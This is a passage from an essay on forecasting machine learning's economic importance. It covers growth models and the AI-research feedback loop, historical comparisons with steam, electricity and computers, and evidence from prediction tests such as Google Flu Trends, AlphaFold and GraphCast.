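| 3 times | 10, 15, 22.5, 33.8 … | Fades |

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 years. Nothing real can double infinitely often, so the sensible interpretation is that growth speeds up until something outside the model stops it. Economists call this explosive growth.

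They usually express the condition as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Growth accelerates without any increase in outside inputs if a 1% rise in the level of technology raises the yearly flow of new ideas by more than 1%. This elasticity is about 1.4 in the top row, exactly 1 in the middle row and about 0.4 in the bottom row.

Machines do the research in the bottom row too, but growth still fades. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any human could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In this model, the explosion follows only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

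Tom Davidson in 2021, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in 2023, made the case for explosive growth across the whole economy. When a rich country gets richer, its people don't have more children, so extra output doesn't bring extra workers or researchers. But if machines could replace people in nearly all work, firms could spend the extra output on more machines, which would produce more output and more ideas. Here the forecast of machine learning's importance does depend on whether machines will match humans, because if machines did only part of the work, growth would still be limited by the number of people available to do the rest.

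### Bottlenecks

The main objection goes back to William Baumol, who pointed out in the 1960s that slowly improving activities take up a growing share of an economy's costs as the others get cheaper. Under Hulten's theorem, a saving in one activity raises total output in proportion to that activity's share, so further savings add almost nothing once the activity costs almost nothing. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this argument to AI in 2017, and Charles Jones has since described the tasks that limit all the others as weak links.

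Suppose a firm has 100 people, each doing one of 100 tasks. Every product needs all 100 tasks, and machines gradually take them over at no cost. The firm's output then depends on how many of the displaced people can do the remaining tasks. The table compares a firm where everybody can switch with one where only one in thirty can, perhaps because the remaining tasks need a surgeon's training.

| Tasks automated | Output if everybody can switch | Output if one in thirty can switch |
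|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 times | 1.03 times |
| 90 | 10 times | 1.3 times |
| 99 | 100 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 | No limit from labour | No limit from labour |

When the second firm automates 90 tasks, three of the 90 displaced people join the ten who are still working. Thirteen people now do the ten remaining tasks, so output rises by only 30%, even though machines do nine-tenths of the work.

Even the first firm doesn't grow especially fast to begin with. If automating the first 50 tasks takes 50 years, output doubles over that time, growing 1.4% a year. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. An economy could therefore grow at an ordinary rate for decades whether or not an explosion was coming, so slow early growth is poor evidence either way.

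Bottlenecks should probably get less weight in a forecast for a century than in one for a decade. Surgeons' wages would rise, more people would train as surgeons, and the second firm would slowly come to look like the first. But retraining doesn't help where the limit is something other than labour. Aghion and Bunel give the example of GNoME, a system that generates candidates for new materials. Somebody still has to test the candidates in a laboratory, even after it has generated several million of them. Similarly, a cleverer designer can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

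AI research has bottlenecks of its own. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary parts, only one of which AI helps to improve. If both parts initially use the same amount of computing, making that one ten times as efficient cuts total computing to 55% of its original level, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5%. Overall efficiency can't more than double, so progress comes in a spurt and then stalls until AI can improve the other part too.

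Chips could be a limit too. AI companies learn a lot from experiments, and by one estimate OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for them and the rest for final training runs. A company with a million machine researchers might still not have enough computers to run all their experiments. Some better algorithms also help only in very large training runs. If most are like this, a sudden improvement in algorithms won't produce a matching improvement in ability until someone has built the data centres. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

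### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues also try to work out whether AI research has already passed the threshold. Their estimate follows one trip round the loop.

Research effort at the leading companies, counting both staff and computing, has roughly tripled each year. Algorithms have also become roughly three times as efficient each year, meaning that the same result takes a third of the computing. As a rule of thumb, then, tripling research effort triples efficiency. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems. The loop sustains itself only if a 7-point gain triples research effort in turn, with no extra people or chips, which means roughly 15% more research effort for each point.

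The actual productivity gain per point looks lower than the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

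Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. People are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. And an engineer who works four times as fast doesn't make research as a whole four times as fast, because experiments still need computers. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would be only 2% to 4% a point.

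The threshold is just as uncertain, however. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 study of the first stage of training. A 2026 estimate from the same list of published estimates covers the entire process and has efficiency rising tenfold each year. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%. The 9% figure is then above the threshold, which reverses the conclusion. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models grew a hundredfold in six months of 2026, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold. If it is, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold rises again.

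The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the value of an extra point seems to be rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress isn't currently sustaining its own acceleration, but could soon. That seems a fair reading of the numbers they chose, though their list of estimates would support a less confident answer about the present.

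Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress. In one model, a loop at 9% with a threshold of 15% would eventually make algorithms improve more than twice as fast as growth in people and chips alone could sustain. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and below 1 the effect dies away. The speed of progress is not a reliable sign of whether AI has passed the threshold, because progress can be rapid below 1 and a system can pass 1 before anyone sees it accelerate.

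Passing the line would not guarantee faster economic growth either. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most work requires. A computer can check in minutes whether a program runs faster, so AI can practise such tasks repeatedly. Running a hospital ward gives much slower and vaguer feedback. AI could therefore improve rapidly at programming and mathematics while the rest of the economy changed little. If the narrow systems produced methods for learning from far fewer examples, though, the gains could spread to broader work quite suddenly.

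The economy can also strengthen the loop. More capable AI brings in revenue, which buys more chips and data, which make AI more capable. This already happens inside AI companies, although investors still supply most of their money. Cunningham and colleagues include such loops in their theory but leave them out of the 15% calculation, partly because they work more slowly. The omission may not matter much over a few years, but it could matter a great deal over a century.

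### From assumptions to growth rates

Growth models turn assumptions about tasks into growth rates in a consistent way, but they don't test those assumptions. Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's rely on the same theorem but differ by a factor of ten, so the theorem can't be used to decide between them. Productivity statistics won't quickly resolve the disagreement either, because 0.07 percentage points a year is too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. A decade of growth well above the earlier trend would count against the low estimate, but a disappointing decade could mean low exposure, slow adoption or small cost savings, which have very different implications for the rest of the century.

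The list of tasks is an assumption too. A list drawn up in 1960 for cheap arithmetic would have left out photography.

The models are more useful for deciding what to measure. For task accounting, the quantity to measure is the share of work where AI is worth its cost, including the cost of adapting and checking it. For the research loop, AI companies could give a randomly chosen group of researchers a newer model than the rest and compare how much each group gets done. They could also publish how much of their research budget goes on running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this.

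## Comparisons with steam, electricity and computers

A growth model needs figures for how large a technology's effect can be and how long that effect takes to appear. Economic historians have measured both for steam, electricity and computers. In all three cases productivity rose decades after the invention, and steam added less to growth than is commonly believed.

### Steam in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In 1830 Britain still got as much power from water as from steam, and steam engines made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts calculated how much the engines contributed to growth in output per worker.

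He divides the contribution into two parts. The first comes from workers having more steam power, and equals the growth in horsepower per worker multiplied by steam engines' share of national income. Between 1870 and 1910, horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year and that share was 2.2%, which gives about 0.09 percentage points a year. The second comes from power getting cheaper. Over the same 40 years, the annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. Across 9.7 million horsepower, this saved £38 million, or 1.84% of GDP, which is about 0.05 points a year. In all, the engines in mines and factories added 0.14 points a year.

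The same calculation for 1760–1800 gives a result close to zero. Horsepower per worker grew even faster then, at 4.3% a year, but income from engines was only 0.1% of national income. A technology can spread very quickly without showing up in national statistics if it starts small enough.

The table adds railways and steamships. The figures are percentage points of annual growth in British output per worker.

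| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | none | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | negligible | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam had its largest effect about 80 years after Watt's patent, mainly because early engines burned too much coal. Watt's design needed 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. High-pressure engines cut that to 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth, but they depended on better boilers, which engineers took decades to develop. Until then, water power remained cheaper for many mills.

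Even the peak of 0.41 points looks small for the technology most people associate with the Industrial Revolution, but over the 80 years from 1830 these contributions add up to about 28% more output per worker. The calculation leaves out inventions that steam prompted in other industries. There were probably few of these before 1850, since inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power, but there may have been many more after that.

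The low estimate by Filippucci and colleagues of AI's effect in the United States, 0.4 points a year, is about what steam contributed at its peak. Acemoglu's much lower estimate of 0.07 points counts only total factor productivity. Steam's peak contribution on that narrower measure was about 0.21 points, three times as much. Someone could therefore accept a fairly modest growth estimate for AI and still think its effect comparable to steam's.

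Growth figures also leave out much of what steam did to people. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, retells Friedrich Engels's account of Manchester's hand-loom weavers, who worked 18-hour days for collapsing wages as power looms took over their trade. Real wages across Britain stagnated in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution while output per worker rose. Steam greatly affected the weavers well before its effect on national growth peaked.

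### Electric motors in factories

The economist Robert Solow once said that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the Stanford economic historian Paul David (1990) replied that an observer in 1900 might well have said the same of electric dynamos. Thomas Edison had made a working light bulb in 1879 and opened a large power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an account of David's work in Faster, Please!. Steam engines still supplied around 80%.

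The delay had a lot to do with factory buildings. A steam-powered factory ran a whole production line from one engine, with drive belts that all turned at the same speed. An article on the History News Network explains that owners therefore built their factories on several floors around the engine. Many textile firms began by only replacing the engine with one large electric motor and keeping the shafts, which brought small gains.

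The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Machines that used a lot of power no longer had to stand near the main shaft, so managers could arrange them in the order of the work. But that meant redesigning the factory. If factory buildings last 40 years and owners change the layout only when rebuilding, one factory in forty converts each year, and half still have the old layout after 20 years, however good the motors are.

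Factories switched to electricity quickly once the change was under way. Electricity had overtaken steam as their main source of power by 1920, and by 1929 electric motors supplied about 78% of factory power (Devine 1983), 45 years after a factory first used one. American productivity growth fell when electrification began in the 1890s and picked up after 1915.

David compared computers to dynamos before anyone knew how computers would turn out, which is an unusual point in the comparison's favour. It implied that the gains from computers would arrive late, and they did. Computing and telecommunications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in American output per hour in 1974–90 and 1.79 points in 1996–2001, nearly three-quarters of all the growth in the later period.

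Crafts questions whether there was a puzzle to explain. Computing contributed 0.68 points even in the supposedly disappointing years, which is more than steam ever did. Part of the gap comes from how American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but the figure would still be about 0.5 without that adjustment. Crafts had already compared steam, electricity and computing by the same method in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), and found computing's contribution relatively large before 1995. He suggests the real paradox is that people expected so much of computers.

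### Electricity and computers side by side

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, tested the comparison with much more data. To avoid having to choose a single invention as the start of each era, they dated it from the year the technology reached a 1% share in the median industry. Electricity reached 1% of horsepower in 1894, and information technology reached 1% of the total capital stock in 1971, the year Intel introduced its first microprocessor.

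The electricity and computer eras both began with slow productivity growth, and both brought more patents and more new companies on the stock market than the years between them. But the price of computing fell by a factor of about 10,000 between 1960 and the end of the century, whereas the price of electricity fell by a factor of about 10 over a longer period. Patents also rose more steeply in the computer era.

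Jovanovic and Rousseau find that, despite that fall in price, computers spread more slowly among firms than electricity had. Electricity reached all branches of manufacturing at about the same time, while some industries made little use of computers until after 1985. The comparison is a bit unfair to computers, because it measures electricity as a share of factory power alone but computers as a share of all capital, including buildings. Households give a cleaner comparison, since the measure is whether a home has the technology. Homes took up personal computers about as fast as they had taken up electricity, which reached nearly 70% of them in 35 years.

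Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest two reasons why cheap computers didn't spread faster. When prices are falling that quickly, buyers can save money by waiting for next year's model. And while electricity needed wires, which were slow to reach rural areas, the main obstacle for computers was probably learning how to use them.

Growth had sped up after electricity's slow start, so they expected the same of computers and forecast that growth in the first half of the twenty-first century would exceed that of the 1950s and 1960s. So far it hasn't, and growth in rich countries has mostly been sluggish since they wrote. Machine learning could still make the forecast come true in the 24 years left, but the historical pattern was a poor guide to the first two decades.

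### How long each one took

| Technology | Invention | Wide use | Peak effect on productivity | Lag from invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1769, Watt's patent | 1830, level with water power | 1850–70 | about 80 years |
| Electricity, United States | 1882, New York power station | 1920, main source of factory power | 1920s | about 40 years |
| Computers, United States | 1971, microprocessor | After 1985, even in slow industries | 1996–2001 | about 25 years |

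The downward trend in the last column depends heavily on the start dates, so it is weak evidence that machine learning will take less than 25 years. Counting from the electronic computers of 1945 makes the computer's lag about 50 years, longer than electricity's. Counting from Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 makes steam's lag nearly 140 years. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2017), in *General purpose technologies in theory, application and controversy*, argue that such technologies rarely have one definite starting date, because each is a body of knowledge that grows over time. Under Jovanovic and Rousseau's 1% rule, which applies the same threshold to both technologies, electricity's lag falls to about 30 years and the computer's stays at about 25. There is therefore good evidence of a speed-up since steam, but little evidence of one since electricity.

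Machine learning's start date is also hard to choose, since researchers were already building learning machines in the 1950s. If we count from 2012, when a deep neural network won a well-known image-labelling contest by a wide margin, the computer's lag would put the peak effect in about 2037, electricity's in about 2052 and steam's in about 2092. All three dates fall within the century, so slow adoption alone doesn't refute the forecast that machine learning will be important in it. But the lags come only from technologies that eventually had large effects, so we can't use them to predict whether machine learning will.

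### A base rate

To estimate that chance, a forecaster could start with how often technologies of this kind have appeared. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar published a list of 24 general-purpose technologies in 2005. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give 16 of them with dates. Four, from the domestication of plants to the waterwheel, are medieval or older. These are the rest:

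| Century | Technologies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 15th | Three-masted sailing ship, printing | 2 |
| 16th and 17th | None | 0 |
| 18th | Factory system, steam engine | 2 |
| 19th | Railway, internal combustion engine | 2 |
| 20th | Electricity, motor vehicle, mass production, lean production, computer, internet | 6 |

That makes 12 such technologies in six centuries, or two per century. If they arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in any given century is 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. At the twentieth century's rate of six per century, the chance is 99.8%. Some scholars count only steam, electricity and computing since the Industrial Revolution began, a rate of about 1.2 per century, which gives a chance of 70%.

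The jump to six could mean that invention has sped up, but it could also mean that we divide recent technologies more finely than older ones. The computer and the internet count separately, as do the internal combustion engine and the motor vehicle, and an economist writing in 2400 might well merge each pair. By the same logic, machine learning might count only as a late stage of the computer.

In any case, 86% is the chance that some general-purpose technology will arrive this century. The chance that a particular candidate will turn out to be one is a different quantity:

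chance for a candidate = candidates that succeeded ÷ all candidates

The list contains only technologies that succeeded, so it doesn't give the denominator of that fraction. If informed people in the twentieth century hailed 20 technologies as the next electricity and four of them were, a promising candidate would have a 20% chance. With the same four successes, the chance would be 10% if they hailed 40 technologies and 50% if they hailed eight. The numerator is also uncertain. Bekar and colleagues note that computers and the internet surprised people by becoming general-purpose technologies, so these two may not belong among the early candidates even though they are on the list.

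Comparisons with steam, electricity and computers leave out technologies that fell short of high expectations. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted in 1954 that people's children would have electricity too cheap to meter. Nuclear power now supplies roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, but customers still pay for it. High-temperature superconductors made the cover of *Time* magazine in 1987 as a breakthrough that could change the world, but they still have only specialist uses. Bekar and colleagues give another example, hydrogen fuel cells, which had many of the right characteristics, but engineers couldn't make them efficient enough to spread across the economy.

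The 2005 list includes nanotechnology, dated to some time in the twenty-first century, and Bekar and colleagues still called it an emerging general-purpose technology twelve years later. Its inclusion was a forecast, so anyone who counts it as a success is using one prediction to support others.

These failures suggest checking a technology's substitutes and cost. Nuclear power had close substitutes, since factories can run just as well on electricity from coal. Fuel cells never got cheap enough. Machine learning already does some tasks for which no hand-written program works, and far more industries use it than used nuclear power in 1954, when no commercial plant had opened. It therefore deserves better odds than the average candidate.

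How much machine learning's progress so far improves its chance of matching steam, electricity and computers depends on how often candidates that failed to do so also got this far. Suppose the starting chance is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and eventual winners are five times as likely as eventual failures to reach this stage. The odds become 5 to 4, a chance of about 56%. Both the 20% and the factor of five are guesses. Any starting chance between about 10% and 50% seems defensible, so this history can rule out near-certainty in either direction but not much else.

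### Whether the category means anything

Alexander Field, an economic historian, doubts that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. As Bekar and colleagues report his argument, generality is a poor guide to importance. The cotton gin did one job but arguably had large effects on productivity, whereas the felt-tipped pen is useful for almost everything but matters little. He also thinks economists have got some of the history wrong, since he considers the steam turbine, not the dynamo, the critical invention for commercial electricity. He questions whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to support general lessons.

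Bekar and colleagues answer that a general-purpose technology must also have no close substitutes, which rules out the pen because a pencil can replace it. They accept that the boundary is blurry, but point out that economists usefully distinguish monopolies from competitive industries without an exact line between them. They reply to the turbine example that electricity, as a technology, is the whole body of knowledge about generating and distributing current, rather than any single device.

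This answers the felt-tipped pen objection but makes the category hard to test. In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patents to check whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. They found that later patents in other fields cited electricity patents less widely than chemical ones, and concluded that electricity didn't fit the usual definitions. Bekar and colleagues reasonably object that the patent for a vacuum cleaner doesn't usually cite electricity, although the machine can't work without it. If patent citations can understate how widely electricity is used, the weak patent evidence that Cockburn and colleagues found for machine learning shouldn't count heavily against machine learning either.

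Bekar and colleagues argue that failing to find the characteristics of a general-purpose technology in a particular technology can never prove that it isn't one, because later research might find them. They compare this to the claim that angels exist, which nobody can disprove by failing to find one. The logic may be sound, but it doesn't help a forecaster, who needs to know what evidence would show a forecast to be wrong.

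Their own example of lasers strengthens Field's case that generality and importance are separate. Lasers meet all six of their criteria, and shops, hospitals and observatories use them. Yet they fitted so easily into existing ways of working that they caused none of the disruption that electricity did. If machine learning turned out like lasers, it would qualify as general-purpose and still disappoint anyone who expected faster growth. The category is a reasonable guide to how a technology might spread, but forecasting how large its effect will be requires separate evidence.

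### Can the great inventions happen again?

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, draws a pessimistic lesson from the same history. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 was exceptional because its great inventions changed so many parts of life at once, and that many of those changes, such as replacing water carried in buckets with running water, could happen only once. Travel sped up from the horse to the jet airliner by the late 1950s and has hardly sped up since. Kishtainy describes these inventions as low-hanging fruit, and Gordon thinks fewer of them remain.

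Gordon's best evidence is how briefly computers raised productivity growth. The surge of the late 1990s was large but faded within about ten years, whereas the earlier inventions supported fast growth for decades. He has also bet the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that American productivity will not grow rapidly in the 2020s.

One reply is that no great invention is ever repeated, but new ones still follow. Electricity came after the railways and changed different things. A survey in 1870 of the inventions still to be made would have missed most of what people did in the next hundred years. Machine learning might also help researchers find other kinds of inventions, which running water couldn't do. This last point depends on machine learning being a method of invention, and the evidence for that is still thin.

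The better reply is to accept most of Gordon's argument and point out that the importance forecast compares machine learning with other twenty-first-century developments, not with electricity. If great inventions really are getting rarer, machine learning has fewer rivals, and it could be among the century's major developments even if it adds less to growth than electricity did. Gordon's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to forecasts of record growth than to forecasts of importance.

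### Large effects over decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's effects to be large but slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and changes in how people and organisations work as separate stages. New methods can appear every few months without speeding up the other stages, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did.

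Others have reached a similar view from the same cases. Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* recalls the late 1990s, when enthusiasts said the internet had made the old economic rules obsolete and would bring big changes soon. Economists who pointed out that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades were basically right. DeLong also expects the gains to come through small, cumulative changes.

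Software can spread faster than machinery. To electrify, a factory had to buy motors and string wires, while a new AI model is available to anyone with a phone on the day of its release. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries had adopted newer ones faster than older ones. Computing also produced its peak gains far sooner than steam did, which is why Kishtainy expects AI's peak gains to arrive faster than those of earlier technologies.

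Personal computers are a problem for this objection, because they got cheaper far faster than electricity but homes adopted them at about the same speed. However, if the obstacle was learning to use them, it should be smaller for a chatbot that takes instructions in ordinary language. AI might also do some of the reorganising. A coding model can rewrite the old software that keeps a firm from using AI, whereas an electric motor couldn't draw up a new factory layout.

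This is a good reason to expect people to start using AI sooner than they started using electric motors, but a weaker reason to expect the gains sooner. Textile mills that replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little until they changed their layout. Economists call this pattern, in which measured productivity dips and then recovers, a J-curve. A hospital can buy an AI system in a week, but changing who may sign off a diagnosis involves regulators, insurers and doctors. But people can change rules and job descriptions without waiting 40 years for a building to wear out. The lag therefore seems likely to be shorter than electricity's in office work and software, but this is much less likely in medicine, construction or anything else that depends on physical plant or official approval.

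## Tests of learned prediction against people and older methods

A hospital benefits from rebuilding its routines around machine learning only if the new predictions are better than the ones it already had. Since the 1950s, researchers have tested this by giving the same cases to a rule fitted to data and, usually, to an expert or an older method, then comparing the errors. The margins vary widely. A learned method largely solved a problem in protein chemistry that biologists had worked on for 50 years. But when 160 research teams used thousands of facts about each child to predict teenagers' lives, they did barely better than a formula with four variables.

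### Formulas against clinicians

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals with formulas. Both predicted outcomes such as whether a student would get good grades, a prisoner would break parole or a psychiatric patient would recover. A typical formula added up points for a few facts, such as age and earlier convictions, and researchers set the points using past cases. In all but one study, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better.

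William Grove and colleagues (2000) repeated the exercise with 136 studies from medicine, psychology and education. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in nearly half of the studies and about equal to the professionals in nearly half, while the professionals were clearly better in only eight. Experience didn't help the professionals much, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview material.

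These results are weaker evidence for learning from data than they look. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that a formula often beats experts even if it gives every fact the same weight. Much of the formulas' advantage came from combining the facts the same way every time. Experts know which facts matter, but they combine them differently from one day to the next and may give two answers when they see the same case twice.

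Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. A formula might give a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction. In practice, professionals make too many such exceptions. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in 1989 that clinicians who could overrule a formula usually did worse than the formula alone.

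But few clinics adopted the formulas. Grove and Meehl (1996) blamed professionals' fear of losing work, belief that statistics about groups don't apply to individuals, and feeling that formulas dehumanise patients. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found another reason in experiments. People who watched a formula make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it do better than a person.

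Lenders did switch to credit scores. A bank loses money when it misjudges a borrower and finds out within a few years, whereas a psychiatrist may never hear how a discharged patient got on. These circumstances probably explain the difference in adoption better than attitudes do. Clinics left a more accurate method mostly unused for decades, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much a method will matter.

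### Predicting a child's life

The formulas in Meehl's review used only a handful of facts, so more data and better algorithms might have widened their lead. The Princeton sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested this in the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in 2020. The data came from a study of American children born around 2000, mostly to unmarried parents, and included nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families from birth to age nine. The 160 teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, and whether the family was short of money for basics, the family had been evicted, the main carer had lost a job, and the main carer had taken job training.

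The teams saw the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers used an eighth for a running leaderboard and kept three-eighths secret for the final scoring. They measured accuracy with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from guessing the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors ÷ the squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, so they removed only about a fifth of the squared error. For the other four outcomes they scored about 0.05.

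The baseline was a regression on four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome itself at age nine, or the closest measure available. The best entries predicted only slightly better than this, and many did worse. The entries' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that the teams were all missing the same things.

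The Fragile Families Challenge included too few families to show that outcomes such as eviction can't be predicted. Germans Savcisens and colleagues (2023) had Danish health and employment records for about six million people, and their neural network beat simpler models by a clear margin at predicting who would die within four years. But deaths may be easier to predict than evictions, and few countries keep records like Denmark's.

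Whether an R² of 0.2 is a failure also depends on what the predictions are used for. In *Limits to prediction*, Narayanan and Salganik (2020) recall that the low scores surprised Salganik, while Narayanan had no idea what to expect and wondered why any improvement wasn't a success. They point out that online advertisers profit from predictions that are not very accurate. A social worker deciding which family to visit would need much better predictions.

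### Google Flu Trends

In 2008, Google began estimating American flu levels from people's searches. Official figures took about two weeks to arrive, and Google hoped to get the same information straight away. It compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 past data points on visits to doctors and kept the 45 terms that fitted best.

Google revised Google Flu Trends after it missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. From August 2011, its estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 its estimate was more than double the official figure. David Lazer and colleagues (2014) compared its average error with that of a simple projection from older official data.

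| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Projection from old official data | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

One cause was the number of search terms. If only one term in a million tracked flu by luck, 50 million candidates would include 50 such terms. Google had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which rise and fall with the flu season because both happen in winter. Google also kept changing its search engine. It began suggesting related searches and offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which probably increased flu searches even when flu cases had not risen.

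As the last row of the table shows, adding the searches to the official data cut the error by a quarter. The searches therefore did contain useful information, and the mistake was to use them in place of the official data.

### Why some outcomes are hard to predict

Narayanan and Salganik wrote *Limits to prediction* for students on a Princeton course, and they present its list of causes of prediction error as hypotheses to test. Some of these causes should matter less as data improves. For example, eviction predictions based only on data about tenants would improve with records of their landlords, since some landlords evict people much more readily than others. But no record will show a crime that someone has only thought about. Accidents and lottery wins also change lives, and nobody knows how much of the error they cause.

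The number of cases also limits prediction. Learning to predict a complicated outcome takes many examples, and cheaper computers can't increase the number of people who have lived. Narayanan and Salganik call this the "8 billion problem". The number of useful cases is often much lower, because what predicts an outcome in one society may not predict it in another.

More data won't remove other causes of error. Distribution shift, also called drift, affects almost everything that involves people. A flu model fitted to the years before 2020, for example, is now applied to a population that has since been through Covid. Small early differences can also grow. A book that sells well by luck in its first week gets more attention and sells more, so even a very good judge of books will often be wrong about sales.

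People may also react to the prediction. If traders expect a share to rise tomorrow, they buy it today and the expected rise disappears. The hypothetical small lender could instead help its prediction come true. If it charges a shopkeeper a higher interest rate because it predicts she is likely to default, the higher payments make default more likely.

These difficulties may not show up in a laboratory test. In cross-validation, the usual method, researchers divide their records into parts and repeatedly test a model on one part after fitting it to the rest. *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (Malik 2020) shows that this overstates a model's accuracy when the records depend on each other. If a husband's loan is in one part and his wife's is in another, the model may be tested on an outcome related to one it was fitted to. Because all the records come from the past, cross-validation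 also can't detect later changes. Malik recommends randomised trials or tests on genuinely new cases, which is how researchers have tested learned prediction in protein chemistry.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested methods for predicting it from the chain alone. Every two years, the organisers collect shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and the contestants try to predict them.

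CASP scores each prediction from 0 to 100, according to how much of the chain is close to its true position. A score of about 90 is comparable to an experimental result. The winners had scored around 40 on the hardest proteins for a decade before Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018. At CASP14 in 2020, its successor had a median score of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall. Its typical error in placing the chain's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team.

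DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 known protein structures rather than programming it to simulate the physics of folding. AlphaFold also uses the amino-acid sequences of related proteins from other species. If two distant positions in a sequence tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit a change in the other. The network learned to turn many such clues into a shape.

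By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold 3, released that year, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with drug-like molecules.

Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found errors even in some parts predicted with very high confidence. They advised biologists to treat the predictions as hypotheses. Some proteins also have no fixed shape to predict. Still, AlphaFold is the best example of learned prediction changing how scientists work, which is what a method of invention should do. It will take longer to find out whether it leads to more drugs.

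### Weather

Since the 1950s, meteorologists have forecast the weather by dividing the atmosphere into a grid and solving the equations of physics for each box, which now takes a supercomputer. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, instead learned from 39 years of global weather records. It predicts the weather six hours ahead from current conditions and those six hours earlier, then repeats the process with its own predictions to produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one machine.

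The machine learning model GraphCast was more accurate than the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), generally considered the best in the world, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and time ahead. Its successor GenCast (2024) produces many possible forecasts to show how uncertain the weather is. It was more accurate than ECMWF's equivalent on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations, up to 15 days ahead.

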